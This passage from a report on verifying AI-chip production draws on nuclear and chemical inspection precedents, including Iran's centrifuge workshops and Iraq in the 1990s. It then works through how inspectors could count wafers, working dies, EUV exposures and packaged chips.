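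The theft that the test is meant to catch therefore barely changes the chance of an alarm. The chance of an apparent loss above 240 kg is about 0.13% if nobody takes anything and about 0.19% if someone takes 8 kg. For a 95% chance of catching an 8 kg loss at the same 0.13% false alarm rate, the plant would have to handle no more than about 170 kg of plutonium a year.

Balancing the accounts every month would help only somewhat. If the 1% error held for each month, σMUF would fall to about 7 kg and the limit to 20 kg, which is still two and a half significant quantities. The operator would also have to measure the whole stock 12 times a year. Adding up the monthly results can expose a slow, steady theft only to the extent that the errors are random and partly cancel out, because repeated weighing doesn't correct a scale that always reads slightly low.

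The glossary separates two ways an operator can try to hide missing material. The operator can record the loss honestly and hope that measurement error will explain it, as in the example. Or the operator can falsify the records so that the books balance even though some containers hold less material than recorded. Inspectors look for falsified records by measuring a random sample of containers.

The number of containers to measure is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number in stock, D is the number that someone would have to empty to obtain the quantity of concern, and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. If a plant has 1,000 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief could get 8 kg by emptying four. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of those four, inspectors have to measure 438 containers. The thief could instead take 8 grams from every container. Measuring any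 one container could then reveal the theft, but only if the measurement were precise enough to detect a shortfall of 0.4%. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks on many containers with precise checks on a few.

Waste is a particular weak point in the accounts because an operator who overstates it can bring material unaccounted for (MUF) to any figure he likes, unless inspectors verify the waste too. Shipments are easier to check because two parties record them. The IAEA compares the shipper's record with the receiver's, so if a drum leaves one plant as 100 kg and the next plant measures 95 kg, the IAEA has a 5 kg difference to explain.

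Chips are easier to account for than bulk nuclear material because wafers, dies and finished packages are separate objects. A chip factory's account should therefore balance exactly, like an account of fuel assemblies. But some dies and packages always fail, so if no one checked the scrap, a factory could hide working chips by writing them off, just as a nuclear plant operator could hide material by overstating waste.

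### Between visits

Seals and cameras show that nobody has touched material since inspectors last measured it. Inspectors can then rely on that measurement instead of measuring everything again at each visit, which would be too much work. They call the unbroken record from seals and cameras continuity of knowledge.

A seal joins the moving parts of a container or door so that nobody can open it without breaking the seal or the container. The IAEA's simpler seals have no electronics. Each closes a loop of metal wire or optical fibre and carries a number and distinctive markings, so that a replacement would look different from the original. Inspectors use each one only once and check it on site with a reader or at headquarters. The electronic seals contain a battery and a circuit that continuously monitors the loop and logs each opening and closing. Encryption protects the log, and inspectors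 can read some of these seals from a distance.

Somebody could cut through the back of a sealed box and leave the seal intact, so inspectors have to examine the container and the way the seal is attached as well as the seal itself. At a chip factory, they would have to check every side of each sealed box of wafers or reels, which is quick for one box but takes longer for a warehouse full of them.

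Cameras record activity around nuclear material, and inspectors review the pictures later with software. At reactors that refuel while running, unattended gamma detectors count the used fuel bundles as they pass into the storage pool. Other unattended detectors sit at a gateway and register any nuclear material that goes through. These detectors work because the material itself emits radiation, which is difficult to fake with an empty box. An AI chip emits nothing comparable, so a counter in a chip factory would need to read a mark, take a picture or receive data from a machine.

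Tampering can leave a physical trace on the housing or make the data fail an authentication check, which confirms that they came from that instrument and that nobody has altered them. The instruments also send regular reports on their condition, so the IAEA can notice a dead battery or disconnected cable within hours if the host allows data to leave the site. Otherwise, it may not discover the fault until its next visit. Whether either side can trust an instrument that the other has handled is a separate problem.

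One IAEA arrangement seems especially useful for a factory. The operator declares an event, such as loading used fuel into a canister, and software compares the declaration with the instrument records. If they match, the operator gets a notice that he may take an irreversible step, such as welding the canister shut. A packaging plant could wait for a similar notice before closing a shipment of AI chips, but the wait would have to be short because the plant might ship thousands of chips a day.

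A gap in the record can have an innocent cause, such as a failed lamp or a seal that staff broke in an emergency. The glossary's remedy is to remeasure the material. Where that would be very difficult, the IAEA normally applies two independent measures so that one failure does not force a recount. Remeasuring works if the material is still there and inspectors know how much there should be. It works much less well in a factory, where the unknown is how many items the plant made and shipped during the gap.

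### Iran's centrifuge workshops

The closest precedent for monitoring the production of AI chips is the IAEA's monitoring of centrifuge manufacturing in a few Iranian workshops. This was part of the July 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and Britain, under which the IAEA also monitored the uranium that went into the centrifuges.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed inside a thin-walled cylinder called a rotor tube to concentrate the lighter isotope that reactors and bombs need. Some designs join several short tubes with flexible metal rings called bellows. Rotor tubes are difficult to make and every centrifuge needs at least one, so a reliable count of tubes sets a ceiling on the number of centrifuges. The count would also reveal centrifuges that Iran had built but not yet installed, which inspectors at an enrichment plant could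 not see.

Annex I of the deal set up this count for 20 years. Iran had to declare all its existing rotor tubes and bellows and report every change. Inspectors could count and number them, including those inside finished centrifuges. Iran also had to declare the machines that made them, mainly flow-forming machines, which stretch metal into thin tubes, and winding machines, which build tubes from fibre. The IAEA monitored these machines and their locations continuously to verify that Iran used them only for work the deal allowed, according to its report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

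Almost every element has a counterpart in the proposals for AI chips: a declared starting stock, a number on each piece, and cameras over specialised machines. But the scale was much smaller. Iran's three main enrichment plants held just over 20,000 centrifuges in mid-2025, fewer than the number of AI chips in some individual data centres. All the IAEA's extra verification in Iran, which covered more than the workshops, cost €10.4 million a year by the agency's estimate.

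The IAEA carried out this monitoring from January 2016. In May 2018 the United States left the deal, and a year later Iran began dropping its commitments one by one. On February 23, 2021 Iran stopped implementing them altogether, and the IAEA lost access to the workshops.

The cameras kept recording after that day under a temporary understanding with the IAEA, but Iran held the recordings and would release them only in return for relief from American sanctions. If diplomats had soon revived the deal, as expected, inspectors could have watched the recordings and filled the gap. But the talks dragged on. In June 2021 an attack that Iran called sabotage damaged the workshop at Karaj, near Tehran. Iran took down the four cameras there, one of which the attack had destroyed. When inspectors saw the remains of that camera, its storage medium was missing.

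That September, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its Board of Governors that Iran's failure to answer requests for access to the equipment was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge. Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, quotes him as adding that the agency's confidence had been falling for some time and had recently dropped sharply. Cameras need servicing and their storage fills up, so even recording that nobody watches can continue only while the host lets technicians in.

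In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA says it lost continuity of knowledge as a result about the production and current stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium concentrate. It says "it will not be possible to restore" this knowledge.

That statement is unusually final for an agency that normally responds to a gap by measuring again. If Iran opened every workshop tomorrow, inspectors could count the rotor tubes they were shown and read the production logs, but they would have no independent record to check the logs against. Centrifuges break, so some of the tubes made since 2021 would be scrap, and nobody outside Iran could tell whether a missing tube had broken or was in use somewhere else.

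For the first four years, Iran's separate safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty still let the IAEA into the enrichment plants, where it could count the installed centrifuges. By June 2025 there were 125 full-sized cascades (groups of linked centrifuges) of four types. The IAEA did not know how many more centrifuges Iran had made and kept elsewhere. An AI-chip inspectorate that lost access to the factories but kept access to declared data centres would be in the same position.

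### From the bombing to late 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States joined in. The IAEA stopped its inspections and then withdrew its inspectors. It reported from satellite pictures that the strikes had destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop and had hit a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan and a building in Tehran where Iran made and tested advanced rotors. Such pictures can't show how many rotor tubes were inside a building when it was hit, or whether anyone had moved them out before the strikes.

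The missing production count became more important after the strikes. They badly damaged the plants where inspectors had been able to count machines, so a new plant would more likely use machines that had not been counted. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that some centrifuges had probably survived. Without a trusted total, nobody could estimate how many were left by subtracting those destroyed.

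The IAEA had by then also lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's enriched uranium, but it said this problem needed urgent attention and did not call the loss permanent. The uranium account is easier to repair because the IAEA has a recent and fairly precise starting figure. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. If inspectors returned, they could measure what was left and compare it with the 440.9 kg estimate, though damaged containers and buried rooms would make the balance much less accurate than usual.

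Inspections stopped again after a new conflict began on February 28, 2026. In June the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) said it could give no information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges, or on whether Iran had stopped making, assembling and testing them. It attributed this to the lack of access to the workshops since February 2021. The Board had specifically asked for the centrifuge inventory the previous November, information that the old monitoring system would have provided routinely.

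A new enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have not visited adds to the uncertainty. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began that day. A year later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was. In November 2026 the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). No public evidence shows that the plant contains centrifuges. But the IAEA has no count of the centrifuges Iran has made, so it can't rule out that enough exist to fill the plant.

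Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on June 17 that envisaged Iran diluting its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, according to the text of the November report on the Iranian news site Tabnak, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Three weeks later, Trump declared the memorandum over. In September, the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. By November, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

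Iran and the Western powers disagree about who is to blame for the disruption to inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. His argument is persuasive about the uranium at the bombed plants, which inspectors could visit until the attacks. It is much less so about the centrifuge workshops, which Iran had closed to inspectors four years before the attacks, although Iran can reply that the United States abandoned the deal first.

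The IAEA says it can't rule out that Iran diverted something, but it has not concluded that Iran did. Monitors can say little more than that after a long gap in monitoring.

One practical lesson for a chip agreement is to send recordings off site as the instruments make them. Iran held the recordings from the start of the interruption, so the IAEA had no usable record for almost 16 months before the equipment was removed. If pictures and counts had been sent out immediately, the IAEA would at least have had a clear date for the end of cooperation and a reliable total up to that day. Gaps also matter more when production is fast. A packaging plant that makes a million AI chips a year would make about 19,000 in one week without monitoring, more than a 10-megawatt data centre can hold.

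### Cameras in Iraq, visits to chemical plants

Iraq in the 1990s is a broader test, because the UN monitored ordinary industry there. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A UN Special Commission oversaw the destruction of the non-nuclear weapons. From 1994 it also ran a permanent monitoring system, alongside the IAEA, to catch any attempt to rebuild them.

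A fermenter can make animal feed or anthrax, and a machine tool can shape a pump or a missile part. The Commission couldn't simply ban such equipment, so it tagged important machines and placed more than a hundred cameras at industrial sites. Many of the cameras sent pictures to a monitoring centre in Baghdad, and teams based there could visit the sites without warning. Iraq had to report regularly on activity at the sites, and from 1996 Iraq and its suppliers had to notify the UN of dual-use imports.

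An inspector can use a tag to confirm that a machine is the one he saw last time and that it is still in its declared place. The tag doesn't show what the machine has been making, so the system also needed cameras and visits. Tags on lithography machines in a fab would have the same limit. They would help show that no machine had been moved to a secret site, but not how many wafers the machines had processed.

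Even when the cameras were working, they depended on Iraqi cooperation. In November 1997, during a dispute over American members of the inspection teams, the Commission reported that Iraq had moved equipment out of view and that someone had covered camera lenses. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002.

A gap in production records can hide real violations and make false suspicions hard to disprove, as it did in Iraq. While the inspectors were away, Iraq developed the Al Samoud 2, a missile that flew beyond the permitted 150 kilometres in tests. UN inspectors supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles in March 2003. The American and British governments also believed that Iraq had rebuilt its chemical and biological arsenals, but after the invasion that month their search teams found no such stockpiles.

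The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, monitors civilian industry much more lightly. Companies report to their governments on chemicals that could be used as weapons or to make them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. The convention's inspectorate in The Hague sends inspectors to some of the plants, but it doesn't keep cameras or resident staff in ordinary chemical plants.

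Plants that handle the more dangerous of these commercial ingredients get at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which may last up to four days. Lower-risk plants get five days' notice, and the visit normally lasts no more than one day. The inspectorate makes about 240 industry visits in a normal year, but several thousand plants are open to inspection, so the average plant can wait more than a decade between visits.

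Such visits let inspectors see whether a plant has equipment suited to making a nerve agent, take samples and compare the records with the declaration. Inspectors don't have to establish exactly how much of an ordinary chemical the plant makes in a year, because the treaty doesn't limit that amount. A chip agreement that only banned certain designs might use the same approach. But under a production cap, an inspector who visited a fab for one day would have to rely on the company's records for its output on other days.

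The same treaty does use continuous monitoring where each item matters. While plants were destroying states' declared chemical weapons, inspectors stayed on site, watched through cameras and checked the count of munitions going in. This work ended because the last declared stockpile had been destroyed by July 2023. An AI chip factory would keep producing, so its monitors would have to stay for as long as the agreement lasted.

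## Counting wafers and dies inside a fab

It should be possible to account for every wafer in a chip factory, but the fab's owner keeps most of the records. To get from a wafer count to a count of AI chips, an inspector also has to know how many dies on each wafer work and whether they are AI dies.

A fab holds a large stock of unfinished wafers because production is slow. According to ASML's annual report for 2025, turning a blank wafer into finished chips involves hundreds of steps and can take up to six months. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month and keeps each one for four months has 40,000 on its floor, in about 1,600 boxes. The number of wafers started in a month can therefore differ from the number shipped for innocent reasons, and an inspector who wants to reconcile the two has to count the boxes still inside the fab.

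### Where the counts arise

The earliest count comes from purchases of blank wafers. The supplier also has invoices, so the fab can't change this number on its own. But it is only an upper limit on output, because fabs use some blank wafers to test their machines and keep others in reserve.

When staff release wafers to the production line (a "wafer start"), the factory's software opens a record for the group, usually a box of 25. Each wafer has its own number engraved near the edge. Overhead vehicles carry the closed boxes from machine to machine. The transport system reads a tag on each box and logs every move, and sensors at the machines check which slots in the box hold wafers. The factory's owner controls these logs. A monitor could count boxes independently with its own camera over the track, but the footage wouldn't show what was printed on the wafers inside.

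A wafer goes through a similar cycle for each layer of its chips. Machines deposit a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, print a pattern with light, develop the pattern and etch away the film that the resist leaves exposed. Sometimes they implant ions, and then they strip off the remaining resist. The lithography machine, or scanner, prints the pattern and logs every wafer it exposes. The fab owns these logs too, but ASML upgrades scanners inside its customers' fabs, so at least one outside company has records of the machines and their rated speeds.

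Before printing, the scanner loads a mask that has its own identifying code. The mask log links exposures to a particular design, which the box and purchase records can't do alone. The owner has more control here than usual because leading fabs make many of their own advanced masks.

The factory's software receives all these data. IBM Research's *Intelligent Fab* describes work on collecting and combining data from a fab's machines, measurements and sensors. Much of what an inspector would want therefore already exists in digital form. But the combined record is no more independent than the logs it is built from, and the fab's administrators can normally correct entries.

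At wafer test, the fab or a contractor records which dies work. The company that designed the chip usually gets the results too, since it is paying for the wafers, so a falsified total would have to match the designer's copy. Defect inspection during production may also provide an earlier estimate to compare with the test results. ASML says its newest electron-beam inspection machine can map defects across a whole wafer up to a month and a half before the final electrical tests.

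The owner can manipulate the scrap count more easily than any other. Staff discard wafers that break or fail a measurement, and a discarded wafer may still carry some good dies. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, broken or defective AI chips count as working until the agreement's technical body certifies their destruction. A monitor could extend this rule to wafers and dies, so that an owner would gain nothing by writing off good wafers.

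The last count is of the boxes that leave the fab. The fab records the shipment and the packaging plant records the receipt, so when different companies run the two sites, each has its own record of the number.

### How hard the records are to change

Suppose a fab wants to hide 1,000 wafers, which fill 40 boxes. If each box goes through 500 logged steps, the fab has to remove or disguise 20,000 entries, as well as the blank wafers, masks, test results and machine time. No clerk could do that by hand without leaving contradictions, but someone who controls all the databases could do it with a program.

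The number of different people who own the records matters more than the number of records. To make false records agree, a privately owned fab that buys wafers from Japan, uses Dutch scanners and makes chips for an American designer would need several foreign companies to lie with it. In a national supply chain, one government may have power over the wafer supplier, the fab, the designer and the packaging plant. The records could then all agree and still be false, so the monitor would have to rely on its own instruments.

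Digital signatures can help stop a fab from altering its records later. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, describes a "digital thread" from raw wafer to finished device, in which signatures and other cryptographic checks tie the manufacturing data to the silicon. If a fab had to sign and hand over its logs every hour, it couldn't rewrite last month's figures when an inspection was announced, but it could still enter false figures in the first place.

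*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys ways to prove that a fab has not tampered with the chips it makes. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends layered checks with neutral third-party verifiers. The paper does not cover counting chips, but its conclusion probably applies there too, because a count can't be trusted if the fab has tampered with the counter.

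### Baker's scheme

Baker combined such layers in an appendix to his study of nuclear verification. He imagined a treaty requiring states to declare their cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them. He described the scheme to show that methods with nuclear precedents could check the declarations, and said explicitly that it was not a policy suggestion.

One way to cheat is to declare the machines honestly but under-report what they make. Baker would guard against this by installing instruments on the machines or their power systems, monitoring the fab's purchases for undeclared materials, and keeping a portal monitoring post to check for undeclared shipments.

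The instruments look like the strongest of these checks because they count wafers during production and give the monitor a record that doesn't pass through the fab's software. Power readings are less precise. A fab's air systems and idling machines use electricity even when no wafers are moving, so a few thousand extra wafers a year might hardly change the readings.

Records of blank wafer purchases can also leave the number of AI chips in dispute. If a fab starts 100,000 product wafers a year and says it used another 20,000 blanks for tests, an inspector will struggle to prove that only 17,000 went to tests and the other 3,000 became AI chips. Portal monitoring is harder with boxes of wafers than with missiles, but the layout of the building can help. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect. The owner of a new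 fab could similarly design it with a single exit for wafers.

The other way to cheat inside a declared fab is to run undeclared machines. Baker would send inspectors to look for them and to compare the building with its declared design to find secret rooms. He would also monitor purchases of machines and parts, and use the portal to check what enters the fab as well as what leaves.

Hiding a scanner would not be enough to evade the instruments, because the wafers it printed would still need coating, etching and the other steps for each layer. If those wafers went through declared machines, the etchers would process more wafers than the declared scanners had printed. A monitor therefore has good reason to put counters on at least two kinds of machine. To evade both counters, the owner would have to hide most of a production line, which would take a lot of floor space and many staff who knew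 about it. Scher and Thiergart's version of fab monitoring includes employee interviews and inventory audits, which both seem well suited to finding a hidden operation of that size.

Baker judged that four measures together could probably detect each attempted violation at least 90% of the time: the machine instruments, the checks for undeclared machines, inspections of chips in data centres and storage, and a waiting period before owners destroy old chips. This judgement rests on an analogy with nuclear inspections rather than a trial in a fab, and it applies to efforts to obtain "many" chips, not a single box.

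Layers of checks also help less when they can fail for the same reason. Two independent checks that each miss 30% of violations would both miss only 9%. But if the two checks use the same factory database, one falsified entry could defeat both.

### From wafers to working dies

Suppose that the wafer count is right. Geometry then gives the number of dies. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *S*, a common approximation is:

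dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For the H100's 814 mm² logic die on a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 86.8 minus 23.4, or about 63 dies, so a box of 25 wafers holds about 1,575 dies. The true number depends slightly on the die's shape and the margins, but an inspector can count the dies on one finished wafer, and that count will hold for every wafer with the same layout.

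Yield is a much bigger problem. Ten thousand wafers carry about 630,000 dies of this size, so each percentage point of yield equals about 6,300 dies. An inspector who thinks the yield is 60% when it is really 62% will miss about 12,600 working dies, more than enough for a 10-megawatt data centre.

The simplest yield model assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that one defect ruins a die. With *D* defects per unit of area, the yield is:

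Y = e^(−SD)

If *D* is 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, an 8.14 cm² die has 0.814 defects on average, and 44% of dies have none. The 10,000 wafers then produce about 279,000 working dies. A 10% error in *D* changes this total by more than 20,000 dies, to 303,000 if the true defect density is lower and 257,000 if it is higher.

An error in the defect density, *D*, affects the yield estimate much less for small dies. At the same defect density, a 100 mm² die, roughly the size of a phone processor, has a yield of about 90%, and a 10% error in *D* changes that by only about one percentage point. Estimating yield from defects is therefore least accurate for the large dies that matter for an AI-chip agreement.

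Real defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more dies defect-free. A common yield model that accounts for this is Y = (1 + SD/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 3, the yield in the example rises from 44% to 49%, which adds about 27,000 working dies. An inspector who knew the exact defect density could still be wrong by that much by using the wrong model.

A "working" die can be defined in different ways. Manufacturers sort tested dies by speed and by how many cores function, and they can sell partly defective processors as cheaper products, as *Semiconductor device fabrication* explains. A fab could report a die with a few dead cores as a reject even though the die might still make a useful AI chip. The agreement would need to specify how much of a die must work for it to count.

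Inspectors would do better to watch the wafer test than to estimate yield from defects, but watching only a sample leaves a wide margin of error. Suppose that the average yield is 44% and that the underlying yield of individual wafers varies with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If inspectors witness the testing of 100 randomly chosen wafers out of 10,000, their estimate of the total number of working dies will have a 95% margin of error of about ±14,500. Cutting that margin to ±1,000 would require witnessing about 6,800 tests, so they might as well put an instrument on every tester.

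The monitor could avoid the yield problem by counting every die as working until someone destroys it under supervision, as in the scrap rule above. The fab would then be accountable for all 630,000 dies, good and bad, and could transfer that responsibility to the packaging plant along with the wafers. The monitor would need only a wafer count and a die layout, so the fab would not have to disclose its yields, which chipmakers guard closely. The drawback is that somebody has to keep track of hundreds of thousands of defective dies until they are destroyed.

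### Dividing exposures by layers

EUV scanners offer a check on the wafer count. A wafer uses one exposure pass each time it goes through a scanner. If every wafer needs *k* passes, the number of wafers can't exceed the total number of passes divided by *k*.

The value of *k* depends on the manufacturing process. Van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* reports that TSMC's first EUV process used up to four EUV layers and that its five-nanometre process, N5, uses up to 14. Van Gerven expected more than 20 for the three-nanometre generation. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) gives 20 for Samsung's three-nanometre process and a figure in the high twenties for the next one. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*, TSMC's four-nanometre process, N4, is largely based on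 N5, so 14 is a reasonable starting point for many of the AI chips in use today.

An inspector without access to the scanners' logs can only estimate maximum output from their rated speed. ASML rates its NXE:3800E, an EUV scanner that reached this specification in 2025, at 220 wafers an hour. A machine running at that speed all year would make about 1.93 million passes. Ten of them could finish at most 1.38 million wafers with 14 EUV layers each, or roughly 87 million dies the size of an H100's. That limit is far too high to be useful for checking a plant's declaration of 100,000 AI wafers a year.

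Upgrades can also raise the ceiling without new machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists the same model at 195 wafers an hour, upgradable to 230. Upgrading the ten scanners from 195 to 220 wafers an hour would raise the ceiling by about 156,000 wafers a year. ASML upgraded machines already in customers' fabs to the new specification in 2025, and it expects to reach 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade, according to IO+'s *ASML’s major chipmaking breakthrough boosts output 50%* (2026).

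Past output is also an unreliable guide. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's stock of EUV machines grew more than tenfold from 2019, to about 200, while the number of wafers it processed with them grew more than thirtyfold. Each machine handled around three times as many wafers, partly because TSMC cut the time machines spent idle or under repair. An inspectorate that estimated production from the 2019 rate per machine would have missed most of it.

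The newest scanners are especially hard to rate. ASML's annual report rates the EXE:5200B, one of its High-NA machines, which use wider optics to print finer detail, at 175 wafers an hour. IT之家's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026) reports that an ASML executive put the same model's achieved speed at 135 in September 2026. Neither source explains the gap, which may come from different test conditions. The executive also said that the machines were available for use 84% of the time, which would also put a fab's actual output below the rated speed.

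A shortage of lithography scanners helps the inspector a little. ASML's customers want more machines than it can supply in 2027 and 2028, according to Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*. Fabs that are short of scanners have a strong incentive to keep them busy, so secret wafers would usually displace wafers that a customer had ordered. That makes hidden production expensive for a company, though a government could decide to pay for it.

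Counters on the scanners give a much tighter limit on wafer output than rated speeds do, because they record actual passes. If the counters show 1.4 million EUV passes in a year and each wafer needs 14, the fab made no more than 100,000 wafers.

This only works if *k* is right. If the fab has quietly removed one EUV layer, the same 1.4 million passes make almost 107,700 wafers, and the extra 7,700 carry about 485,000 dies. Such changes also happen for ordinary reasons. Byrne's *N3E Will Be TSMC's Main 3nm Node* explains that N3E has fewer layers that need two EUV exposures than the original three-nanometre process. High-NA scanners will also lower the number of passes, because they can print in one exposure some patterns that now take two or three. To be safe, the monitor has to divide by the lowest number of passes that could produce a working chip, which loosens the limit further.

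Rework makes the wafer count even less certain. When a printed pattern is misaligned, staff can strip the resist and print the layer again, which uses another pass but produces no extra wafer. Suppose a fab declares 100,000 wafers, which normally need 14 passes each, and says that rework added 5%, for a total of 1.47 million passes. If rework actually added only 1%, those passes would have made nearly 104,000 wafers, almost 4,000 more than the fab declared.

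When several products share a production line, the total number of EUV passes doesn't show how many wafers of each were made. If a fab runs one process with 14 EUV passes per wafer and another with 20, a total of 1.7 million passes could mean 50,000 wafers of each type, or 100,000 of the first and 15,000 of the second. If an AI chip and a phone chip use the same process, even a perfect count of passes gives only the combined number of wafers.

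Chinese fabs need a different calculation because they can't buy EUV machines. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has made seven-nanometre chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners by printing fine layers in several steps. According to Tom's Hardware, this method takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine using EUV. At 34 passes per wafer, a DUV scanner rated at 295 wafers an hour could finish at most about 76,000 wafers a year. The monitor would have many more machines to watch, because Chinese customers bought an estimated 70% of ASML's immersion DUV scanners, the most capable DUV type, in 2024. These scanners also print most layers of ordinary chips.

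The monitor can avoid most of these problems by choosing a single layer and recording the number of every wafer printed there, which makes *k* equal to one. This works because every finished wafer has to go through each layer of its design. A reworked wafer shows up as the same number twice, and test wafers that never reach that layer aren't counted. The instrument would need to read each wafer's engraved number, or at least photograph it, instead of just counting passes. It would also need to know which mask the scanner was using so that the monitor could tell products apart.

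### AI wafers among phone wafers

A fab can print AI chips and phone chips on the same scanners in the same day. An inspector has three main ways to tell the wafers apart, and the more certain methods require more access to the chip design.

#### Mask custody

A fab can't print a chip design on a wafer without the design's masks, so a monitor could register the masks and count how often the scanner uses each one. The monitor would only need to control one mask for an essential layer, out of a set that can include dozens, because every working die needs that layer. Between production runs, the mask could stay in a cabinet sealed by the monitor.

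This method depends on knowing that the fab has no unregistered copies of its masks. Masks wear out and collect dirt, so fabs have good reasons to make duplicates. The code on a mask's frame is also easy to copy, so the instrument would have to check some of the mask's pattern before each run, and that pattern is part of the chip designer's intellectual property. Even a monitor that read only the codes would reveal how many wafers each customer had ordered, and competitors would pay for that information.

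The inspector can tell whether a registered mask is for AI chips by examining the first wafers made with it, without reading the design file.

#### Die size

Die size is the easiest thing to check on a finished wafer. A camera can photograph the grid of lines along which a saw will later cut the wafer. Large and small dies are easy to tell apart, since about 63 dies of 814 mm² fit on a wafer, compared with 640 dies of 100 mm². The check reveals almost nothing that a buyer couldn't learn by opening the finished product and measuring the die.

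But die size can only narrow the search, because some server processors, network chips and graphics processors for games also have large dies. Designers can also build an AI chip from several smaller dies joined during packaging, as AMD does with some of its products. If an agreement counted only dies above 400 mm², designers would soon make their dies smaller than that. Size is most useful for ruling out wafers. At least until designers adapt, an inspector who sees 640 tiny dies on a wafer that the fab declared as phone chips has little reason to look further.

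#### Sampling

For the wafers that remain in doubt, inspectors can take a random sample and look at the circuits. They can look for large repeated blocks of circuits for matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in AI, and for the part of the die that will connect to HBM. The HBM itself, which marks out a finished AI chip, isn't present on a bare wafer. A photograph of the surface shows mainly the top wiring, so seeing the lower layers may require equipment that can look through the silicon or a test that destroys the die.

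The number of wafers an inspector must examine depends on how the misdeclared ones are spread across boxes. Suppose a fab ships 10,000 wafers in 400 boxes of 25 and declares them all as phone chips, but one box contains only AI wafers. An inspector who opens boxes at random and checks every wafer inside must open 360 boxes, or 9,000 wafers, for a 90% chance of finding that box. Picking wafers at random from the whole shipment takes about 880 for the same chance. Taking one wafer from each box takes only 400 and is certain to find it, because every wafer in that box is an AI wafer.

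The fab could respond by mixing its wafers. If it spread the same 25 over 25 boxes, checking one wafer per box would have only a 64% chance of finding any of them. Checking two per box would raise the chance to 88%. If inspectors routinely photographed every wafer, they would not need to sample for die size and could concentrate the closer, more intrusive examination on large dies.

Sampling shows the inspector more about a chip than the other methods do. A detailed image of the circuits could help a competitor copy the design, so a fab will want to limit how sharp the image is and who sees it. A low-resolution image that shows only the layout of large blocks, not individual transistors, might be enough to recognise an AI die. Nobody has published a test of this on wafers from a mixed production line.

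Even close inspection will leave some cases ambiguous. The same graphics die may go into a gaming card or a data-centre product, depending on how many of its cores work and what the packaging plant attaches to it. A monitor at the fab could count these dies and record their type, but their final use would remain unknown until packaging. Mask logs, die size and samples also do not show whether the named customer is a front for someone else.

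## Matching dies, memory and finished chips at packaging plants

At the fab, an inspector often can't tell whether a graphics die will end up in a gaming card or a data centre. The inspector can tell at the packaging plant, where machines either mount the die beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or leave the memory out. Parts from several suppliers also arrive there, so an inspector can compare the quantities of these parts with each other and with the number of finished chips.

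### How the parts come together

Nvidia's B200, a chip for AI data centres, contains two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks. TSMC joins them with a version of CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology.

The logic dies usually arrive as whole wafers, with an electronic map of the dies that passed the wafer test. Staff stick each wafer to a film and saw it, and a machine picks off the good dies and leaves the failed ones on the film. If a wafer has 63 dies and 44% of them work, the machine takes about 28 and leaves 35. Photographs of the film before and after picking would show how many dies went into production. They would also show the fab's yield, so the fab will want to limit who sees them.

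HBM arrives as finished stacks that the memory maker has already tested. Each stack has a base die with eight, twelve or more memory dies on top, connected by vertical wires through the silicon.

The plant also needs interposers. An interposer is a thin layer of wiring under the dies and memory that carries far more connections between them than a circuit board could. In the original form of CoWoS, the interposer is one large piece of silicon. The B200's interposer has small silicon bridges set into a moulded layer.

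Assembly starts with many interposers still joined in a single round wafer. A machine places logic dies and memory stacks face down on each interposer and attaches them with thousands of tiny solder bumps. The plant fills the gaps with resin, grinds the top flat and saws the wafer into modules, one per interposer. It then mounts each module on a small, dense circuit board called a substrate, fits a lid and tests the finished package.

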